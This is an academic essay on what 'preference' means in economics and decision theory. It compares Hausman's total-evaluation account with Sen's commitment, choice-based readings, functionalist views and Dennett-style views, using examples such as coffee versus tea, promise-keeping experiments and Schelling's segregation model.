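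Animals raise a similar doubt. Thoma notes that researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, which presumably do not deliberate exhaustively. Schulz (2024), in *Phylogenetic Economics*, argues that data on animals' decisions can neither confirm nor disconfirm economic theories of choice. A pigeon that chose consistently would still be a counterexample to the claim that consistency always requires exhaustive weighing. But a pigeon in a laboratory has only a few options, and Hausman was writing about the enormous number that people face. Hausman has since accepted Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, so he now limits his account to human preferences.

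Hausman replies to Angner that economists need no theory of how people produce complete and transitive rankings, because people don't produce them. He admits that some of his wording invited Angner's interpretation. He explains that a total ranking leaves nothing out but can be careless, ill-informed or based partly on a whim. To call preferences evaluations is to say "only that they are rankings that influence choices".

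This reply removes the implausible mental work, but it also changes the account, because a ranking can influence choices without involving any judgment that one thing is better than another. The account still differs from the choice reading in two ways. The ranking is separate from the choices it influences, so it can help cause them, and it can cover things that nobody could choose between, such as Elizabeth's accepting Darcy and her refusing him. But we can no longer learn from a person's ranking what they think is worth choosing.

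Hausman's explanation of "total" has changed in a similar way. In 2012 he said that a total ranking takes into account every consideration the person judges relevant. In 2023 he said that "total" means every influence on her choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, works through her preferences. Suppose a shopper always takes the right-hand tin from a row of identical tins, though she would say that its position makes no difference. She is indifferent between the tins by the 2012 definition, but prefers the one on the right by the 2023 explanation. Hausman treats both formulations as true of the same ranking, which is correct only if nothing she would consider irrelevant influences her choice. An economist predicting which tin will sell first needs the 2023 formulation, while someone who wants to know what the shopper cares about needs the 2012 one.

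Angner also argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. Physicists can use the word "electron" correctly by knowing the laws and experiments it appears in, and economists might use "preference" in the same way. Angner credits Hausman with "a useful model of the theory", which is more modest than a definition.

Hausman answers that a definition helps economists understand what they are already doing and see that their explanations will be trivial unless they explain how people form preferences among actions. Yet he also says that economists' mistaken remarks about preference have, fortunately, had little effect on their work. This supports Angner, because if a wrong definition does little harm in economics, economists can probably manage without the right one. The definition matters more to someone who wants to use an economist's fitted utility function to learn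 about the shopper herself.

### Coffee, tea and fine-grained options

Thoma argues that people do not have the mental states that mentalists need. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the kitchen on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day.

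He can't represent her preferences as consistent if he models her choices with just two options, "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea". Neither option can rank above the other on both days, and she isn't indifferent, because each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had misplaced it and she had to look for it. He has to describe the options in more detail, including whether she has a meeting, whether she is late and whether the tea is running out.

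His model now compares options such as "coffee on a morning with no important meeting, when she is not late and there is enough left for the flatmate". Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to such fine-grained options. Half asleep, the agent thinks of coffee and makes some. She likes coffee better than tea and dislikes being nervous in meetings, but she has never compared these fully described mornings. She would have made tea before a meeting, so her choices still fit a consistent ranking. That is enough for decision theory to apply to her on the choice reading. Thoma argues that it does not apply on the evaluative reading, because she has no such ranking in her mind.

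A mentalist could reply that the agent's mind weighs these considerations without her noticing. Thoma accepts that this may happen, since the thought of a meeting would block the agent's usual impulse. But the weighing could lead directly to a choice, without producing an attitude to the whole option. In one psychological theory Thoma cites, a person evaluates one aspect of an option at a time and acts once the running total passes a threshold.

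Thoma thinks we lose no explanation by leaving out the extra attitude. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says she did it "because I preferred it", adults learn almost nothing from her answer. They want to know what she likes about the new card.

Hausman replies that choices are no more fine-grained than attitudes. For example, Thoma has coffee one day and tea the next, and an economist who has watched her on many mornings may still be surprised when she drinks tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat. Hausman says that context independence is an idealization on either reading of preference, and that it is harmless if the omitted details don't affect the choice in question.

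Hausman is right about observed choices, but Thoma also counts hypothetical ones. There can be a fact about which of two drinks a person would choose with a sore throat and no meeting, even if she has never been in that situation or thought about it. Hausman could reply that there is also a fact about how she would rank the drinks if asked. But Thoma cites evidence that people typically construct such rankings on the spot, so her answer might not describe what moves her when she chooses.

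Beck's reply relies instead on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles. On this view, a person's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to make coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. The mechanism responds to every detail that affects her choice, and she need not be conscious of it.

Beck argues that preferences understood in this way do explain something. Suppose an economist sees Thoma only on days without meetings and fits a utility function that always puts coffee above tea. The function fits every observed choice, but it is wrong about the mechanism behind them, which is sensitive to whether she has a meeting. Ascribing a preference therefore rules out some possible mechanisms behind her choices, and Beck thinks this information is not available on the choice reading.

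But the function is also wrong about what she would choose before a meeting, so a defender of the choice reading who counts hypothetical choices can reject it without mentioning a mechanism. Beck's example is a better objection to defining preference by actual choices alone, which Thoma does not do. Beck's functionalism does let mentalists ascribe preferences without requiring conscious attitudes to fine-grained options. But on this view, a preference may be a mechanism that never compares two whole options, which is even further from a judgment than Hausman's rankings are.

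### Preference as a judgment of betterness

Some decision theorists hold a more demanding view than Hausman's. Thoma reports that Richard Bradley and James Joyce take preferences to be all-things-considered judgments about which option is more desirable or more worthy of choice. A judgment can be mistaken, and a person can defend it with reasons or withdraw it when the reasons turn out to be bad. Someone who ranks coffee above tea on a whim has a ranking that influences her choices, but there may be nothing for her to be mistaken about.

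Hausman's 2012 definition of an evaluation was close to the judgment view. But in *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory*, he objects even to reading A ≽ B as "A is at least as good as B", because the axioms are about preferences, not judgments of goodness. He would read it as "the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent".

The two views disagree about whether someone can prefer one outcome to another without judging it to be better. A mother might want her daughter to win a race and drive all night to get her there, yet not think her daughter's victory would be better than a victory by the girl in the next lane, who has trained just as hard. On Hausman's 2023 account, she prefers her daughter's victory; on the judgment view, she does not. A defender of the judgment view might say that she judges it better from her own point of view. But if this means only that she ranks it higher,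 the judgment view is no longer more demanding than Hausman's.

In a separate article on decision theory as a guide to rational choice, Thoma (2021) proposes that preferences track how desirable an option is in light of all the person's relevant attitudes, whether or not the person has judged this correctly. She rejects the idea that preferences are themselves judgments. On this proposal, people can be wrong about their own preferences, though ideal deliberation could correct these mistakes.

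In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) connects desire with goodness without making desire a belief. He responds to the philosopher David Lewis, who had used decision theory to disprove the claim that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good. Broome proposes instead that the strength of her desire equals the thing's expected goodness, the average of how good it might turn out to be, weighted by probability. He thinks followers of Hume, who separate desires from beliefs, can accept this as readily as their opponents.

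Suppose a patient can have a treatment that is certain to do 4 units of good, or one that has a 45 per cent chance of doing 10 units and otherwise does nothing. The expected goodness of the risky treatment is 4.5, so by Broome's thesis she should desire it slightly more. Yet she thinks the safe treatment would probably turn out better. Her preference for the risky treatment therefore can't be a belief that it would turn out better, though her preference depends on her beliefs about how much good each treatment might do. A defender of the judgment view could reply that she judges the risky treatment to be the better gamble, and that this judgment is her preference.

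Broome's thesis applies only to rational people. If the patient ranked the safe treatment higher simply because the other one frightened her, she would not meet his standard, but she would still have a preference on Hausman's account.

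## Choosing from commitment

On Hausman's account, the woman who gives up a film to keep her promise to her sister prefers going to the concert. Sen thinks she may have chosen against her preference.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interest, which Edgeworth had called the first principle of economics. He described two ways concern for others affects what people do. Suppose you learn that someone is torturing prisoners. If the knowledge makes you sick, Sen calls your concern sympathy, and you would feel better if the torture stopped. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls it commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, quotes his remark that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

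Sen also told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. Asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one, and the second boy replies that this is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleased him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, because it was the polite thing to do, even though he wanted the large one.

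In the simplest cases, a committed person chooses an option she expects to be worse for her than another. But Sen allowed a broader definition. If the woman expects to enjoy the concert more than the film, but would have gone even if she expected to hate it, she may also be acting from commitment. She sacrifices nothing by going, so nobody could identify the commitment by looking for a sacrifice.

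### One ranking with several jobs

Sen thinks economists use a single ranking for too many purposes. In Lehtinen's summary, this ranking is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually chooses. Sen wrote that someone who saw no difference between these would be "close to being a social moron", even if her choices were perfectly consistent.

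The vocabulary of revealed preference makes it easy to confuse what someone chooses with what benefits her. An economist who sees the woman choose the concert records that she prefers it and assigns it a higher utility, which so far means only that she chose it. If he then reads "utility" as personal benefit, he concludes that she did what was best for herself, without any evidence about how the evening went. The same reasoning would imply that anyone who chooses consistently is pursuing her own advantage.

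The economist John Harsanyi had already described people as having two rankings, one for their ethical preferences and one for their subjective preferences. Sen considered this progress, but pointed out that having two rankings doesn't determine what someone will do when they conflict. He proposed ranking the rankings themselves.

Suppose a diner can order lamb, fish or lentils. There are six ways to rank the three dishes without ties, including these:

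- Her tastes: lamb ≻ fish ≻ lentils.
- A compromise: fish ≻ lentils ≻ lamb.
- Her moral ideal: lentils ≻ fish ≻ lamb.

A ranking of rankings might put her ideal first, the compromise second and her tastes third. She could say that she would be a better person if she ordered by the compromise, but not as good as she could be. She can't express this judgment with a single ranking of the dishes, because it compares whole patterns of choice. The commentary's example is "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". According to the commentary, such a wish can influence what someone orders.

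Hausman could accept all of this. If the diner orders lentils because of her wish, the wish has affected her total ranking of the dishes. If she orders lamb and regrets her tastes, the ranking of rankings records something that her total ranking of the dishes leaves out. But Sen's proposal doesn't remove the difficulty he found in Harsanyi's, because we can know that the diner places her ideal above her tastes without knowing which she will follow tonight.

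### Choosing against welfare and choosing against preference

"She chose something she didn't prefer" can mean that she expected another option to be better for her, or that she ranked another option higher after taking everything into account. Philosophers call the second case counter-preferential choice.

Suppose the woman expects the film to add 6 units to her welfare and the concert 4. Keeping her promise matters to her as much as 3 more units of welfare, though it won't make her better off. Her total evaluation of the concert is then 4 + 3, or 7, against 6 for the film. By going to the concert, she gives up 2 units of expected welfare and gets the option she ranks higher overall.

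So Hausman can agree that people knowingly choose what is worse for them. In his example, a voter may prefer that one party control the Senate even though she is rightly convinced that the result won't affect her own interests.

To choose against her total preference, the woman would have to give the promise its full weight, still rank the film above the concert, know that she could see the film, and go to the concert anyway. Hausman's account excludes this because the ranking is total. If she went to the concert out of loyalty to her sister, her ranking must already include that loyalty.

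The same rule excludes some cases unrelated to duty. A man on a diet eats a second slice of cake while judging that he shouldn't. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. On Hausman's account, he prefers to eat the cake. According to Lehtinen, Hausman accepts that economists' concept of preference is unsuited to discussing such problems. Sen's committed person differs from the dieter because she does what she thinks she has good reason to do.

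Sen later illustrated commitment with a passenger enjoying the sun from a window seat on an aeroplane. His neighbour, who wants to play a computer game, asks him to lower the shade. The passenger thinks the game is silly but lowers the shade.

Hausman denies that courtesy constrains the passenger the way a shade stuck shut would. Constraints, he argues, are facts about what a person can choose, and the passenger can leave the shade up. In his view, the choice seems to go against the passenger's preference only because an observer has misdescribed the options. Given that the passenger accepts the rules of courtesy, he most prefers to lower the shade.

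Lehtinen finds it implausible to say that the passenger preferred to lower the shade, and points out that the passenger isn't mistaken about his options. Hausman and Sen also agree about what moved him, so the facts of the case can't settle their disagreement. Lehtinen's appeal to plausibility has some force against anyone who claims to be reporting ordinary usage, but less now that Hausman concedes that his total sense conflicts with how most people think about their choices.

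### Hausman's case for one concept

Hausman includes commitments in preferences mainly because economists want to predict choices. He asks, "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?"

In the prisoner's dilemma between Adam and Eve, Adam gets 1 unit more from Hawk than from Dove whatever Eve does, so a theorist who reads the payoffs as his preferences predicts that he will choose Hawk. But suppose the payoffs leave out Adam's belief that exploiting people is wrong. If including this belief lowers Hawk's value by 2 units, Dove comes out 1 unit ahead whatever Eve does. The theorist can now predict correctly, but the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Hausman concludes that economists should also investigate how players arrive at such preferences.

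Lehtinen suggests that Sen could instead put the commitment in the solution concept, the rule for getting from payoffs to choices. Adam would keep his original payoffs, and the rule might be that people who have promised to play Dove do so. This gives the same prediction, but on this description Adam chooses against his preferences.

The need for predictions therefore gives economists a practical reason to count commitments as preferences, but doesn't force them to. Lehtinen admits that it would be hard to write down what commitments imply in different games, or to say when such a rule applies. He favours total payoffs, but thinks it is hard to say in general whether a commitment belongs with preferences, constraints or solution concepts.

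Hausman can also keep a single concept of preference and still distinguish the woman's welfare, her moral judgments and her enjoyment of films. He just doesn't call any of them her preferences. This answers much of Sen's complaint about the rational fool, whose mistake was to ignore these differences, whatever names he used.

### Acting on goals that are not one's own

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defended Sen in *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001). She argued that which principle it is rational for people to act on depends on how they first identify themselves. If Adam sees himself as an isolated individual, he asks what he should do given what Eve may do, and Hawk is better for him whatever she does. If he and Eve see themselves as members of a group, each asks "What should we do?" Both do better if they both play Dove than if they both play Hawk, so between those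 two plans they should choose the first, and each then has a reason to play Dove.

Adam also plays Dove if we subtract 2 from his payoff for Hawk, but his reasoning is different. He would then play Dove even if he knew that Eve would play Hawk. On Anderson's account, his reason depends on their acting together, so it may disappear if Eve doesn't regard herself as part of the group. Hausman could include this in Adam's ranking by making Dove better only when Eve cooperates. But that ranking would result from how Adam thinks of himself and Eve, and an economist who wanted to explain it would still need something like Anderson's account.

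In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), the philosopher Philip Pettit doubted Sen's bolder claim that a person can act on someone else's goal without adopting it. He found nothing puzzling in a person who changes her goals out of concern for others. But on the usual view, people who act intentionally are trying to bring something about. If the passenger lowers the shade so that his neighbour can play, then letting the neighbour play has become one of the passenger's goals, even if a minor one.

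Sen disagreed in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), holding that a person can follow rules that take her beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. He argued that living in a society gives people reasons to consider what others are trying to do. As a rough parallel, a chess player trying to win moves her bishop diagonally because the rules require it, without wanting diagonal bishop moves for their own sake. Pettit could say, probably correctly, that she has the goal of playing by the rules, but this uses "goal" for anything that guides an intentional action, much as Hausman uses "preference".

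Another defence, in the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), grants that nobody can pursue another individual's goal without making it her own, but holds that some goals are shared and do not reduce to individual ones. This fits two people carrying a sofa upstairs better than it fits the aeroplane case, where the passenger and his neighbour don't seem to be doing anything together.

### Two experiments on motives

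Sen wrote that merely observing choices can't provide evidence for commitment, and that economists would also need introspection and discussion. Two later experiments drew more evidence from choices than this might suggest by changing what the other person would know or had been told.

Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes reported the first in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006). They used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide 10 dollars with a stranger, who has no say. After the dictators had decided, but before the receivers heard about the game, the researchers offered the dictators the option to take 9 dollars and leave. The receiver would then get nothing and never learn about the game.

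A dictator who cares only about her own money should stay and keep all 10 dollars. One who also wants the receiver to have money could stay, keep 9 and give 1. Neither has a reason to leave, yet 11 of 40 dictators left in the first study. In the second, 9 of 21 left the ordinary game, but only 1 of 24 left a private version, in which receivers got any gift as part of their payment for another task and so would never learn of the game, even if the dictator stayed.

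A gift of 2 dollars in the ordinary game is therefore weak evidence that the giver wants the receiver to have 2 dollars. She may give to avoid disappointing someone who expects a share, or to avoid looking mean. The experiment does not fully separate these two motives, and it doesn't show that the dictators who stayed and gave were insincere. But it counts against reading every such gift as commitment, because a person who thought she had a duty to share would not fulfill it by paying a dollar to keep the receiver from learning about the game.

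In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg separated two possible reasons for keeping a promise by switching participants' partners. People might keep a promise because they gave their word, or because they have raised someone's expectations and don't want to let that person down.

Pairs of participants first exchanged messages, often promising to be generous. One member then became the dictator and could either keep 14 euros and leave the other with nothing, or take 10 euros and give the other a five-in-six chance of 12. Before this decision, Vanberg gave half of the dictators a new partner. The dictators knew about the switch and could see the messages their new partner had received, but the new partner did not know about it. A recipient who had received a promise from someone else would therefore expect as much as before.

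If dictators cared only about their partner's expectations, it shouldn't matter who had made the promise. About 73 per cent of dictators who had made a promise chose the generous option when they kept the same partner. When they were switched to a new partner whom somebody else had promised generosity, only about 54 per cent did. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

The inference is much less secure for any one dictator. Of every 100 dictators, 73 were generous. If 54 would have been generous without having promised this partner anything, and promising made nobody less likely to be generous, then only about 19 were generous because of their promise. Expectations can also matter. In a later experiment, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) varied what promisors thought their partners expected, and promisors were more likely to keep their word when they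 thought their partners expected more.

Neither experiment could have found counter-preferential choice. Vanberg described his result as a preference for keeping promises. A follower of Sen could say that the same 19 dictators overrode their preference for 14 euros, and both would predict the same behaviour in the next session.

### A discovery or a definition

It is an empirical claim that people sometimes choose what they expect to be worse for themselves. Whether they ever choose against their preferences depends on what "preference" means. Hausman's total sense rules this out by definition. If "preference" means expected welfare, or a ranking that leaves out duties, then anyone who keeps a promise for its own sake, despite expecting to be worse off, chooses against their preferences.

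The woman may weigh her promise against the film, or she may treat the promise as settling the matter. A friend could test this by offering her better films, and then money, to skip the concert. A good enough offer should change her mind if she is weighing the two, but no offer should if the promise settles the matter. Even in that case, an economist could write down a total ranking that places every evening on which she keeps her promise above every evening on which she breaks it. The economist would be right that she chose the top of that ranking, though Sen would also be right that she never compared the concert with the film.

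The choice of words affects what people infer from her evening. Her total ranking correctly puts this concert above this film. But if her friend leaves out the promise and concludes that she prefers concerts to films in general, he will buy her the wrong ticket for her birthday. Researchers can make a similar mistake if they treat annotators' labels for chatbot answers as the annotators' own preferences when the annotators were following rules they disagreed with.

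## Dispositions, causal roles and patterns of interpretation

The natural explanation for why Tony eats at Pizza Vesuvio is that he prefers it to Bella Napoli. But if preferring Vesuvio is the same as choosing it, this means only that he chooses Vesuvio because he chooses it. Nothing causes itself, so a preference identical to a choice can't be one of its causes. Critics regard this as a serious objection to the choice reading, because economists often cite preferences to explain what people do.

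Binmore accepts the conclusion, just as he denied that Adam chooses Hawk because its payoff is higher. In a passage Vredenburgh quotes, he calls this kind of explanation the "Causal Utility Fallacy". In his example, Pandora chooses b rather than a, but not "because the utility of b exceeds the utility of a".

Binmore can say this because he thinks the theory is for forecasting choices. Vredenburgh wants the theory to explain as well, since a theory that explains is better, other things being equal, than one that doesn't. She has defended the explanatory power of behavioural preferences in two ways.

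### Explanation by unification

In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) argues that the objection relies on a view of explanation that defenders of revealed preference should reject. She recommends a unificationist account, on which we explain facts by showing that many follow from a few patterns. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers falling apples, tides and the orbits of planets.

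For example, if a shopper always buys the basket with the highest value of xy, that short formula covers what she buys at every combination of prices and income. An economist who uses the formula to explain Tuesday's purchase does more than repeat that she made it, because the formula also covers thousands of other purchases.

This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't tell us why the pattern exists. The formula is an equally good fit for a shopper who spends half her money on each good. If she does this by dividing her cash between two envelopes, she might buy differently if the shop stopped taking cash, and we couldn't have predicted that from the formula.

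### Schelling's model of segregation

In her later article, Vredenburgh argues that behavioural preferences can be causes, as long as they are dispositions rather than single choices. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated housing.

In her version, dogs and cats live on a grid, with at most one animal in each square. Each animal has a threshold, the smallest share of its neighbours that must be of its own kind for it to stay. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 stays if at least 40 per cent of its neighbours are dogs. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets its threshold. The model contains nothing about why the animals move.

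A street with eight plots is enough to see how this works. Each animal has at most two next-door neighbours, so a threshold of 0.4 means that it needs at least one of its own kind. Dogs (D) and cats (C) start out alternating, with two empty plots at the end, and take turns from left to right.

| Turn | The street afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | D C D C D C – – |
| The first dog finds nowhere better and stays | D C D C D C – – |
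| The first cat moves next to the last cat | D – D C D C C – |
| The second dog moves next to the first | D D – C D C C – |
| The second cat moves to the far end | D D – – D C C C |
| The third dog joins the other dogs | D D D – – C C C |

The street ends up completely divided, even though every animal would have been content with one neighbour of each kind. If all the thresholds had been zero, no animal would have moved. Vredenburgh reports that on the full grid, two groups of about the same size settle into a random pattern when the threshold is below one third and a segregated pattern when it is above one third.

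She assumes that a cause is, roughly, something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. On that account, the thresholds help cause the segregation. This is not circular, because a threshold is not the same thing as a move, and the third cat has the same threshold as the others but never moves.

Vredenburgh goes further and argues that the thresholds sometimes explain segregation better than the residents' motives do. Some residents may dislike the other group, while others may want a mixed neighbourhood as long as at least 40 per cent of their neighbours are like them. If they all move at the same threshold, the street divides in the same way. Their motives would then be an irrelevant detail in the explanation, like the colour of a bowling ball that knocked over the pins.

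The motives do matter to anyone who wants to change the thresholds. Vredenburgh notes that an educational programme might lower some people's thresholds and raise others'. She accepts that a psychological explanation is often better for a single person's choice, because the person's reasons can also help explain what she chooses when new options appear. So Schelling's model shows that dispositions can explain what happens to a street, but it gives much weaker support for using them to explain why Pandora chose b.

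### Beck's rebuttal

Beck rejects the causal defence of the choice reading, in response to Vredenburgh's 2020 article and similar arguments. He does not discuss Schelling. His argument starts from the independence condition on gambles. Suppose a customer prefers coffee to tea, and prefers a coin toss that might win her a coffee to one that might win her a tea. On Hausman's reading of the condition, her preference between the drinks determines her preference between the gambles.

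If her preference between the drinks is just her choice of coffee, we should be able to test this by changing only that choice. If somebody grabs her hand and pushes it towards the tea, whatever led her to choose coffee is still present, so she will still pick the coin toss for coffee. Her choice of drink therefore did not cause her choice of gamble. Both choices had another cause, which Beck represents as a black box.

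If we instead changed her choice of drink by changing what is in the box, her choice of gamble would change too. But Beck asks how this version of the choice reading would differ from functionalism.

The example of the pushed hand is a good argument against identifying preferences with actual choices. It doesn't count against identifying them with dispositions, because pushing someone's hand doesn't change her dispositions. Beck's question is harder for Vredenburgh to avoid. She includes giving a resident new beliefs and desires among the ways someone could, in principle, change the resident's threshold.

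Beck also considers the suggestion that claims about preferences are really claims about how context affects choice. In an example he takes from Guala, Tony and Vincent both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to go ahead but expects nobody else to contribute, while Vincent hates Christmas fairs. A defender of the choice reading can distinguish the two men by what they would do in other contexts, since Tony would give if he expected his neighbours to. But Tony also regrets that there will be no fair, and Beck thinks the choice reading has no straightforward explanation of why this regret is evidence about what Tony would do.

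She could reply that people who express regret have usually given when others did, which would make regret a useful sign of what Tony will do. But regret would help only where somebody had already observed this connection. On the evaluative reading, we can expect the connection in advance, because the regret and the future gift both come from what Tony wants.

### Preferences as states with a role

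Dietrich and List answer the causal objection by treating preferences as distinct from behaviour. As functionalists, they hold that beliefs are states that represent features of the world from the agent's perspective, and that preferences are states that direct the agent's actions. Tony's preference for Vesuvio is then a real state of Tony that helps cause his walk there.

We can identify such a state without knowing how the brain produces it. Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that appears in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can predict it will go there. Making the same prediction from the cat's nerve cells would take an impossible amount of information.

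Guala agrees that preferences are real and help to explain behaviour, but he doesn't think they are always mental. He defines a disposition as a set of causal properties that lead something to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt, for instance, is disposed to dissolve in water. On his view, a preference is a disposition to choose, and the relevant circumstances include the agent's beliefs. We can ascribe a preference without specifying its causal basis, Guala's term for what connects the circumstances to the behaviour.

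That makes some explanations useless, as in Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But it also lets us generalise across cases that work differently inside. Guala imagines that Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza and has since refused pepperoni three times. The first time, the thought of pepperoni made him feel sick. The second time, he remembered the poisoning and decided against it, and by the third he refused out of habit. It is correct to say he had the same preference each time.

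### A committee with a cyclic preference

All three of Tony's mechanisms are psychological. To show that some other mechanisms are not, Guala describes a university committee that has to rank three candidates for a job. University rules require the committee to compare them two at a time and decide by majority vote.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
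| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

Members 1 and 2 vote for Smith over Jones, members 1 and 3 for Jones over Brown, and members 2 and 3 for Brown over Smith. So the committee prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith, although each member's ranking is transitive.

One person's choices can form the same cycle. Suppose the candidates are cars, and the rows of the table rank them by comfort, speed and price. A buyer who wants to save effort might always pick whichever of two cars is better on most of these criteria, and her choices would then form that cycle.

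The buyer might escape the cycle by thinking harder about how much each feature matters to her, or by seeing the cars presented differently. Neither would help the committee, because nobody on it is confused. Someone would have to change the voting rules to remove its cycle. The two cases have the same pattern of preference but need different explanations, which Guala sums up in the slogan "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

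Guala also points out that economists and biologists routinely apply choice theory outside the human mind. When researchers make mice work for different kinds of water, the mice's behaviour fits a well-defined demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. He thinks these animals genuinely have preferences, because their behaviour changes systematically with costs and benefits. By the same standard, even a person's drug habit would fall outside choice theory if it didn't respond to cost at all.

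Hausman limits his account to human preferences, so the committee is not a counterexample to it. But his concession means that the mathematics of preference can apply to something that makes no evaluations.

Dietrich and List's functionalism could apply to the committee, since List and Pettit have argued elsewhere that organised groups can be agents with their own beliefs and preferences. Guala replies that extending mentalism this far would be worthwhile only if a single science could explain the preferences of people, groups, crabs and robots, which he considers unlikely.

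### What economists want from psychology

In *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, Clarke thinks that we can't settle whether economists should study psychology until we say what economics ultimately aims to find out. In his example, Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for hearing a Beyoncé song. One economist might only want to know which song she will choose from each menu. Another might also want to know what she would choose if she had grown up among Beyoncé fans, whether she feels disappointed when she gets the wrong song, or where her brain encodes these two utilities.

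Eve's report that she wasn't disappointed is direct evidence if economics aims to describe her feelings. If economics aims only to predict her choices, the report is useful only if disappointment turns out to indicate what she will choose. The same goes for brain scans. On this view, an economist can use psychological evidence without adopting a psychological theory of preference.

Clarke also presents functionalists with a dilemma. Suppose a functionalist claims that growing up among Beyoncé fans would have raised Eve's utility for Beyoncé above her utility for Aerosmith, and that she would then have chosen Beyoncé. Someone who cares only about dispositions can leave out utility and say that if Eve had grown up among Beyoncé fans, she would have chosen Beyoncé. Clarke argues that the two claims are equivalent, except that the functionalist adds that Eve's utility is a genuine variable.

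If almost anything can count as a genuine variable, requiring utilities to be genuine variables adds very little, and functionalism becomes a view about dispositions. The functionalist could require utilities to be encoded in one region of the brain, but economic models would then depend on risky claims about the brain, the kind of dependence functionalists wanted to avoid.

A milder requirement is that the variable could, in principle, be set to other values. Clarke thinks this is risky too, because it implies that some intervention could make a shopper rank 100 apples first, followed by 2, 3, 0, 1 and 99 apples. He doubts that anyone's choices are so malleable. A functionalist could respond that a genuine variable need not take every value, just as a dial is a real part of a thermostat even if it turns only from 10 to 30 degrees.

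### Preferences as patterns for an interpreter

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to ascribe preferences without looking for a separate state behind each one. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dietrich and List cite him in support of explaining behaviour at the level of minds rather than brains.

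Dennett's best-known example is a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful to anyone playing against the program. But the program contained no instruction about getting the queen out early. The tendency resulted from many instructions working together.

Dennett holds that such a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a complete list of the details and still predicts reliably. Don Ross, a philosopher of economics, applies this idea to economic agents. He holds that preferences are real patterns in what agents do, and that an economist need not find each one in somebody's head. This view is close to the choice reading, except that an interpreter ascribes beliefs and preferences together and can use anything the agent says or does as evidence, including Tony's regret.

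### Comparing the positions

Suppose someone claims that Tony prefers Vesuvio to Bella Napoli. The positions differ on what would make the claim false and on what besides Tony could have such a preference.

| What a preference is | The claim is false if | Does it support predictions in new conditions? | Can firms, animals and machines have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actual choice | Tony did not choose Vesuvio over Bella Napoli | Not by itself | Yes, if they choose |
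| A disposition that depends on belief | He would not choose Vesuvio if he believed both were open | Yes, while the disposition lasts | Yes |
| A state that directs action | No state of his steers him towards Vesuvio over Bella Napoli | Yes, while the state lasts | Yes, if they have such a state |
| A pattern for an interpreter | Treating him as preferring Vesuvio does not help to predict him | Yes, while the pattern lasts | Yes, if this helps to predict them |
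| Hausman's total evaluation | He does not rank Vesuvio higher overall | Yes, while the ranking lasts | No, the account covers only people |

All the positions except the first support predictions, on the assumption that something stays the same. They differ in how they help when it might change. If Vesuvio changes its chef, an economist who knows only that Tony is disposed to go there has to wait to see whether he still goes. One who knows that he ranks it higher for its crust can ask whether the new chef makes the same dough. As Guala points out, knowing the causal basis of the disposition would help just as much, so this is a reason to investigate causes but not to call them mental.

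### Which disagreements are verbal

Guala calls the controversy "only partly terminological", and his disagreement with Dietrich and List over the word "mental" seems to belong to the terminological part. All three agree that preferences are distinct from behaviour, work together with beliefs and can have many physical bases. Dietrich and List call such states mental because of the role they play, while Guala reserves the word for what psychologists of human decision-making study. Each side could adopt the other's vocabulary without changing any prediction about Tony or the committee. Whether one science can explain both Tony's preferences and the committee's is an empirical question.

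Vredenburgh's disagreement with functionalists is also verbal in some cases. If something inside each cat makes it move when it has too few cats next door, functionalists can call this a coarse-grained mental state and Vredenburgh a behavioural disposition. She objects that functionalism ascribes minds to things that intuitively have none, but this objection is about which states should be called mental.

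Her other cases raise a substantive question, rather than a verbal one, about where stable patterns of choice come from. In a competitive market, a firm may have to maximise profit to survive, whatever its managers care about. She also borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant that takes a crooked path home because the beach it crosses is uneven. To predict what the firm or the ant will do next, we should study the market or the beach. Someone who assumed that every stable pattern of choice came from a ranking inside the agent would study the firm or the ant instead.

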